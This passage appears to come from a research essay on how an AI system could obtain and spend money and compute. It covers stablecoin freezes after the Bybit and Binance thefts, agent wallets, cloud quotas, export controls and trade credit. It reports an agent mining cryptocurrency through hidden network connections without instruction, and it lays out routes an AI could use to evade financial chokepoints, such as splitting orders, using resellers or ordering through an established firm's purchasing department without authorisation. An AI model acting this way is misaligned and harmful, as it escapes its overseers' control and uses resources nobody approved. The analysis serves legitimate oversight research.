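Coins counted as "traceable" if investigators could follow them, even if no one could take them back. After two months, investigators could still see more than two-thirds of the money, but exchanges and others had frozen less than 4% of it. Elliptic, another blockchain analysis firm, found that the thieves laundered more than $1 billion within six months, according to Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea’s Crypto Theft Machine Shows No Signs of Slowing*. That left at most about a third of the money to be laundered. The amount still unspent may have been smaller, but the blockchain shows only where coins went, not what the thieves bought.

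In August 2026, Bybit said in a statement carried by AAP that it had recovered about $48.4 million and that about $30.5 million more was frozen. Together, these amounts were about 5% of what was stolen, 18 months after the theft and with help from police in several countries. The FBI team that handles bank transfers froze 58% of the money in its 2025 cases, although it took only cases that met its criteria.

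### Stablecoin freezes and the Binance theft

Stablecoins have an issuer who can freeze them, unlike ether and bitcoin. A stablecoin is a smart contract that records how many tokens each address holds. If the issuer adds an address to the contract's blocklist, the contract will no longer transfer that address's tokens. Some issuers can also destroy the blocked tokens and create replacements for the rightful owner.

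On October 29, 2026, hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* calls it the largest crypto theft on record and attributes it to TraderTraitor. The thieves emptied wallets on ten blockchains, mostly within about 20 minutes, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the $6.3 bil. hack on Binance* (2026). They took about 65 times as much as BMP lost through Pix, most of it in a fifteenth of the time. They reached only the wallets that Binance keeps online for withdrawals, and Binance said most of its customers' assets were in cold (offline) wallets.

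Tether, which issues the largest dollar stablecoin, froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main wave of transfers. Circle, which issues the second largest, froze $823 million three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). A TRM executive said the two companies had frozen about $2.4 billion within roughly the first hour (EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026)). Chowdhary's *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (2026) gives a similar figure for the hour after the alarm.

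Later efforts added much less. Elliptic, which puts the theft at $6.43 billion, counted $2.85 billion frozen in early November, and the figure was unchanged in Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) on November 22:

| Where the money was | Amount | Share of the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | $2.85 billion | 44% |
| In wallets linked to the thieves | $2.35 billion | 37% |
| Elsewhere | About $1.2 billion | 19% |

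The frozen share is more than ten times Bybit's, mainly because much of the money stolen from Binance was in stablecoins. A few days after the theft, the thieves still held more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, which no issuer could freeze.

Some of the frozen money was in assets other than stablecoins. Arbitrum, a payment network built on Ethereum, has a small Security Council with emergency powers. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) reports that the council moved stolen assets without the thieves' key. A network that can do this has something close to Denton's chokepoint, even though its users hold their own keys.

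Freezing stolen money doesn't return it to its owner. Binance said the day after the theft that it had begun recovering assets, according to CBS News' *How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole*, but more than three weeks later it had not confirmed how much it had recovered. By November 23, it had obtained a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion from a court in Abu Dhabi. The order targets unidentified people and comes with a list of 26,000 linked addresses that investigators can update, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*. The order should help Binance stop the money at exchanges, but it can't make the Bitcoin network reject a payment.

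The thieves used a lot of automation, or at least worked very quickly. Within about five days, Elliptic had traced more than 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets, or about one transaction every 11 seconds. It found no evidence that AI agents had made the decisions, according to Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026). Ordinary software can send payments at that pace, so an AI would add more by choosing where to send them than by sending them faster.

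Thirty-seven minutes is fast for a company that must confirm a theft and identify which addresses to block, but very slow compared with software. It is probably close to the best an issuer can manage, because the victim was the world's largest exchange and raised the alarm itself. A small business whose agent emptied its wallet might take days to notice and might not know whom to contact.

The GENIUS Act, an American law from July 2025, requires licensed issuers of dollar stablecoins to be technically able to freeze or destroy tokens when they receive a lawful order, and to follow anti-money-laundering rules. The Act takes effect by January 18, 2027 at the latest, but Tether and Circle were freezing tokens long before then. In the EU, issuers of stablecoins tied to one currency must be licensed banks or electronic money firms, which puts them under the EU's sanctions and money laundering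 rules. Since July 2026, every crypto exchange serving EU customers has also needed a licence.

If an AI had earned its stablecoins lawfully, the authorities would need some other legal reason to order a freeze. If they had one and knew the AI's addresses, they could have all the stablecoins there frozen at once. This supports Denton's expectation that stablecoin issuers would become chokepoints inside crypto. Marino and Juels's argument that crypto removes such controls is stronger for ether and bitcoin.

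### AI agents with wallets

An AI agent can create a crypto wallet in moments, because a private wallet is little more than a secret key and needs no identity check. Marino and Juels describe AgentKit, a product from the exchange Coinbase that lets an agent manage a wallet and put its own smart contracts on a blockchain. Some ordinary wallets now include an agent that acts on typed instructions.

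The payment standard x402 lets websites charge agents in stablecoins without opening an account for them. When an agent requests something that costs money, such as a page of market data, the site replies with a price and a payment address. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request with the payment attached. The site checks the payment, or has another company check it, and sends the data. The exchange can take a few seconds, so an agent could buy from hundreds of sites in the time it takes a person to fill in one registration form. Most of these purchases are small, and a daily cap on the wallet would still limit the total.

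How much control people keep depends on who holds the key. A company that holds it for the customer can refuse a payment, as a bank can. If only the agent has it, people would have to take the key or stop the machine the agent runs on to stop a payment. Qu and colleagues consider what might happen if such an agent copied itself. If each copy had a separate wallet, the developer would lose control of the money. If all the copies shared one wallet, the developer could slow them by emptying it. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer shared wallets at first, or a system in which each copy passes on part of its profits, because developers would make money from either arrangement. Early self-funding agents may therefore be easier to stop than later ones.

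The best-known incidents so far are mostly mistakes. In one that Marino and Juels describe, an agent named Lobstar Wilde meant to tip somebody about $100 in Solana's currency but sent tokens worth $450,000. In another, an attacker tricked an agent called AIxbt into sending $100,000 worth of ether. A limit of $1,000 per payment, measured in dollars whatever the token, would have blocked both payments. Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders was about 2,000 times as large as Lobstar Wilde's, but Citibank knew who had received the money and could sue them.

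These losses show that some agents could spend large sums without anyone checking the payment, but they are poor evidence that an AI could get rich. Marino and Juels mention two other cases that are better evidence. Terminal of Truths, an agent with its own wallet, promoted a joke cryptocurrency that it owned, and its holding rose to more than $1 million. Selling might have raised less, since a large sale can collapse the price of a thinly traded token. Researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, also found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Mining pays whoever contributes computing power, so an agent could earn this way without finding a customer or passing an identity check, but it would first need computers, which Alibaba was supplying in this case.

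### How much stablecoins buy

An AI that avoided banks entirely would have to find sellers who accepted cryptocurrency. McKinsey and the data firm Artemis estimated that stablecoin payments, such as bills, wages and money sent to relatives, came to about $390 billion a year at the end of 2025, out of total stablecoin transfers of around $35 trillion a year, or $96 billion a day. Much of the rest was trading, or people and companies moving tokens between their own wallets, so the total makes finding such sellers look easier than it would be.

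| | Per year | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| All stablecoin transfers | $35 trillion | $96 billion |
| Actual payments | $390 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Payments between businesses | $226 billion | $620 million |

So only about 1% of the value transferred paid for anything outside crypto. These payments were less than half of what FedNow carried in 2025, and FedNow is a small part of the American payment system. Some recipients probably converted the tokens into ordinary money soon afterwards, so even this 1% relied partly on off-ramps. An AI paying such a supplier would not need a bank account itself, but it would depend on the supplier's exchange continuing to accept the tokens.

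Still, a market of $620 million a day is large for one buyer. An AI that spent $100,000 a day on computing would account for about 0.016% of business payments in stablecoins, so the size of the market would hardly limit it. At $10 million a day, it would account for 1.6% and would have to find many more sellers or a few very large ones.

Regulators may also limit how far stablecoins spread as everyday money. Under EU law, the issuer of a dollar stablecoin must stop creating tokens if people in an area that shares a currency use it for more than a million purchases a day, worth more than €200 million in total, on average over a quarter. The cap doesn't cover euro stablecoins, so a European supplier could accept those instead.

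## Turning money into large purchases

An AI agent with money in a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet still needs a willing seller. Critics of takeover scenarios suggest that buying things takes much longer than paying for them. This is usually true of machinery and buildings, but an established customer can reserve dozens of AI chips before its payment has gone through.

The table gives rough times from the buyer's first inquiry to the seller's acceptance, which commits the seller to the deal. These times assume that the seller has what the buyer wants, and they exclude manufacture and delivery.

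| Purchase | What the seller checks | Known buyer | New buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online service | Whether the card works | Seconds | Minutes |
| Freelance work | Whether the client has deposited the fee | Minutes to a day | Minutes to a few days |
| Rented computing | The customer's quota and payment | Minutes to hours | Days to weeks |
| Equipment worth millions | Ownership, credit and where the goods will go | Days | Weeks or months |
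| Property | Proof of funds | Days to weeks | Weeks |
| A whole company | Financing and the buyer's reputation | Weeks | Months |

The agent would also have to stay within any spending limits its owner had set, and if its money was in shares it would have to sell them first.

Sellers of online services ask few questions because they can cut off a customer whose payment fails. But a company whose card has a $10,000 limit can't charge $100,000 to it, even with $1 million in the bank. If it paid off the card every three days, it would make its tenth $10,000 purchase 27 days after its first. Some sellers don't require a card. Qu and colleagues cite OpenRouter, which sells access to AI models and accepts cryptocurrency.

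Freelance websites often hold the client's money in escrow until the client approves the work, so the freelancer doesn't have to trust the client. Qu and colleagues also mention RentaHuman, a site where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks, such as inspecting a warehouse. An AI could send 1,000 offers at once, so hiring 1,000 people might take little longer than hiring the slowest one to reply.

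### Cloud quotas for new customers

Cloud companies set a quota on how many servers or chips each customer can use at once. For AI chips, a new customer's quota is often zero. According to Microsoft's *Manage and increase quotas and limits for resources with Azure Machine Learning*, a quota is "a credit limit", and having one doesn't guarantee that any chips are available. Quotas protect the cloud company from customers who run up a bill and disappear. Microsoft describes a request for a higher quota as a checkpoint against fraud and sudden, unintended large deployments.

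Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, may give a new account less than its standard quota. AWS can approve, partly approve or refuse a request for more, and an increase can take a couple of days. It advises customers to use at least 90% of some quotas before asking. Suppose a new account can run one server, and each request takes two days and doubles the quota. Reaching 16 servers would then take four requests and eight days. An AI could send each request as soon as it qualified, but it would have to pay for servers at each stage to show that it was using its quota.

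When deciding whether to raise a customer's quota, Google considers past usage and any penalties for abuse, according to its page *How to request more project quota*. In *How to increase Nvidia T4 CPUs quota for new paid users?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a paying customer with a quota of zero could request only "between 0 and 0" chips. Google's automatic message cited the account's usage history and suggested contacting the sales team. A reply in another thread, *Quota*, said the team would get in touch within two to three business days. A new customer who wants many chips may therefore have to convince a salesperson, though Karnofsky is probably right that cloud companies rarely need to meet their customers in person.

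The wait can be much longer. Shank's *New startups can't acquire cloud resources* describes weeks of correspondence with AWS over a new company's quotas. Shank's own AWS account, opened in 2009, already had higher quotas than its owner would ever need. This is one frustrated customer's experience, so such a long wait may not be typical, but AWS treated the same person very differently on the two accounts.

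Newer systems favour established customers even more. Since November 2025, AWS has been able to raise a customer's quotas automatically as their usage grows (AWS, 2025). Microsoft sorts customers of its AI model service into seven tiers, and assigns the first tier partly based on the customer's existing relationship with the company. An AI that had spent a year running a small, lawful business on rented servers might therefore expand within hours, while one with a new account could wait weeks.

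### $100,000 of cloud computing

AWS rents out AI chips in reservations called Capacity Blocks. *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips at $98.84 an hour, a rate due for revision in October 2026. At that rate, renting two servers for three weeks would cost $99,631.

AWS confirms a reservation immediately, then charges the full price up front. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing*, the charge takes between five minutes and 12 hours, and AWS releases the servers if the charge fails. In the table, both companies already have a bank account and a way to pay the full amount. The times for opening the cloud account and reserving the servers are estimates.

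| Step | New company | Established customer |
|---|---|---|
| Open a cloud account | 1 hour | Already done |
| Get a large enough quota | 2 days to several weeks | Already done |
| Find and reserve the servers | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| AWS processes the payment | 5 minutes to 12 hours | 5 minutes to 12 hours |
| Total | 2 days to several weeks | 15 minutes to about 12 hours |

For the established customer, payment could take most of the time, which is the opposite of what the critics claim. The new company might fare better than the table suggests, because under AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* these reservations are exempt from the ordinary limits on renting servers. But some customers have received error messages saying their account limits were too low for Capacity Blocks.

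Some reservations can start within 30 minutes, and AWS doesn't allow cancellations. An owner who discovered an agent's order an hour later could shut the servers down but couldn't cancel the reservation.

Much larger purchases are possible in the same way. AWS lets a customer reserve up to 256 servers for any one date. With B200 chips, these would cost about $607,000 a day, so a customer could spend $50 million in 82 days without buying any hardware. This would require AWS to have that many servers free and nobody at the customer to notice the bill.

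### Rules on identifying cloud customers

American banks must identify their customers, but the main proposal to require the same of American cloud companies, published by the US Commerce Department in January 2024, covers only foreign customers. According to the law firm Baker Botts, cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to verify these customers' identities, keep records, and tell the government when foreigners used their servers to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a database entry based on a March 2025 copy of the document, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

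The government has instead extended its chip export controls to some computing rented by companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. Under a rule in force since November 19, 2026, suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to these companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. The Commerce Department's export agency, BIS (2026), says the rule should stop customers from getting around chip restrictions by renting computers in other countries.

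Data centres abroad that serve large customers will therefore need to know who owns those customers. A January 2026 rule on selling certain chips to China also requires the recipient to check its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use (Federal Register, 2026). The House of Representatives has voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which is meant to close what Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* calls the "cloud GPU rental loophole".

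These measures mainly concern where a customer or its parent company is based. An AI acting through an American company with American owners would usually satisfy them without anyone having to check whether a person was choosing what to rent. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated computing purchases, which would be more relevant to an AI. But many ordinary companies use software to rent extra servers when they get busy, so cloud companies would face the same false-alarm problem as banks.

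### Checks on equipment buyers

A company that sells AI servers has to find out who owns the buyer and where the chips will go. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that a seller needs a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is based in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere. The November rule added licence requirements for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American parent. An American company buying for a site in Ohio might pass these checks in a day, while a Malaysian start-up would need a licence, which could take weeks or months.

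Large companies also check new suppliers before buying from them. Among 3,047 companies, the median time to set up a supplier in the purchasing system was three days, according to *Average cycle time in days to set up a supplier* by APQC, a research organisation that compares how companies carry out routine work. Graphite Connect's *The 2026 Supplier Data Benchmark Report* gives an average of 18.8 days and a maximum of 91. Graphite Connect sells software for this task and surveyed only a few dozen procurement leaders at Fortune 500 companies, so its figure is a poor guide to smaller firms. Of those leaders, 55% said increased risk was the main obstacle to moving faster.

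These delays would affect an AI agent inside a large company when it bought from an unfamiliar seller. They would also affect an AI that ran its own business, because a large client might not pay until it had approved the business as a supplier. But a small company run by an AI would have no purchasing department to slow its own purchases.

### Trade credit

Many business sellers deliver first and send a bill, a practice called trade credit. An established buyer can therefore get goods without having the money to pay for them yet. In 2025, sellers took an average of 39 days to collect payment, according to Billtrust, which sells software for managing customers' bills. The credit a buyer uses is

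credit = purchases per day × days before payment

A company that bought $100,000 of goods a day and paid after 39 days would owe $3.9 million at any time. If the seller limited this debt to $2 million, the company would reach the limit after 20 days and have to start paying sooner.

To set that limit, sellers look at the buyer's finances and record of paying others. If a company wants more credit than its recommended limit, Creditsafe's *Customer Credit Decisions* advises checking whether the company usually pays late and whether it already owes a lot. A new company has no payment record, so it often has to pay in advance. Cloud companies are also cautious with new customers. AWS stops new accounts from making certain long-term commitments that require no upfront payment, then lifts the restriction automatically after a while.

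Credit approval took a median of five days at 528 consumer goods companies, according to APQC's *Customer Credit and Invoicing Key Benchmarks*. A seller would probably take longer to review a $50 million server order than a supermarket's order for cereal. APQC's *Credit Approval Cycle Time* (2026) attributes most delays to missing information and inefficient procedures, including unnecessary handoffs between employees. An AI could avoid delays from missing information by sending a complete application. Sellers can fix their own procedures, and one of Billtrust's customers cut its approval time from two weeks to less than a day by moving applications online.

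Trade credit creates a gap in the financial controls that Denton wants to use. When a trusted company orders servers on credit, there is no immediate payment for a bank to question. By the time the bill is due, the company may have been using the servers for a month. Closing its bank account at that point would leave the seller unpaid but wouldn't turn off the servers. During those first weeks, the seller is the only outside company that could notice something is wrong.

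### $50 million of AI servers

If a server with eight advanced chips costs $400,000, a buyer with $50 million can order 125 servers, or 1,000 chips. The table compares two American buyers: a new company with the full amount in cash, and an established customer with a contract and a large credit limit. The times are illustrative and apply to sales that need no export licence.

| Step | New company (business days) | Established customer (business days) |
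|---|---|---|
| The seller quotes a price | 5 | 1 |
| The seller checks the buyer, its owners and the destination | 10 | 1 |
| The seller arranges a deposit or approves credit | 5 | 2 |
| Lawyers agree the contract | 10 | Already done |
| Both sides approve the order and the seller accepts | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 32 | 5 |

The new company's deposit could arrive by wire within hours, so faster payments would save it little time. Overlapping the checks, the deposit and the contract would save much more, cutting the total from 32 days to 17. An AI that answered the lawyers' questions instantly might then cut the contract to five days, but the total would stay at 17 because the seller would still need ten days to check the buyer.

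The seller might ask for a letter of credit instead of a deposit, which is a promise from the buyer's bank to pay once the seller produces documents showing that it has shipped the goods. This protects the seller from a buyer that can't pay, but the bank takes on that risk and would probably want a new customer to set aside most or all of the $50 million first. The bank would also review the deal, so another institution could ask why a company formed last month needs 1,000 chips.

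### Property and companies

Someone with cash can agree to buy an American warehouse within days or weeks. The buyer usually puts a deposit in escrow, then has several weeks to inspect the building and confirm that the seller owns it. Either side may be able to withdraw during that time, so a signed contract does not yet secure a building for the buyer's servers.

A famous buyer can agree a deal to buy a company quickly. Elon Musk offered to buy Twitter for about $44 billion on April 14, 2022, and its board accepted 11 days later. Musk arranged bank loans within about a week of the offer and gave up the right to examine Twitter's accounts in detail beforehand. He didn't take control until October 27, after trying to back out. If an unknown company had made the same offer, the board would probably have needed the first 11 days just to check whether it was real.

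### Splitting orders or using an established firm

An AI could try to avoid the slowest checks by splitting a large purchase into smaller orders from different sellers. Ten sellers could check the same buyer at the same time, so ten orders of $5 million might take only a little longer than one. In Billtrust's data, sellers approved 78% of applications for trade credit in 2025, but a new company's chances would be worse than average. Sellers also often use the same credit agencies, so they might all turn the AI's company down for the same reason.

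Cloud companies and regulators have anticipated some kinds of splitting. AWS applies its limit of 256 servers across all the accounts in a customer's organisation, so opening more accounts within the organisation doesn't raise the limit. Microsoft requires a separate quota request for each subscription. The American export rule adds together the computing power of data centres that are linked and work as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold just by spreading its chips between buildings.

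Splitting an order is also more useful for some purposes than others. Training a large model on many chips works best when the chips are close together and have very fast connections, which is why AWS groups the servers in a Capacity Block. An AI that only wanted to run more copies of itself could put each copy in a different place, so small orders would suit the replication that Qu and colleagues describe much better than training a stronger model.

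Buying through an established firm would save more time. In the server example, it cuts the wait from 32 business days to five and may remove the need for cash. An AI could do this by working as an agent in the firm's purchasing department, persuading the firm's managers to place the order, or paying a reseller. A reseller would charge for its service and might want to know who the final customer was, since export rules can still apply when chips change hands later. Buying an old company for its reputation would probably take longer than waiting for the seller's checks, and the change of owner might lead suppliers to review the company's credit.

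An established firm's reputation also helps only with the kinds of purchases it usually makes. If a chain of dental clinics that spends $200,000 a year on computers ordered $50 million of AI servers, the order would exceed its credit limit and probably prompt a phone call to its finance director, and the clinics would have no room for the 125 servers. A cloud company or AI developer that buys thousands of servers a month would have the credit, the buildings and a believable reason for the order. Its own staff would therefore be more likely than the seller to notice that nobody had authorised it.
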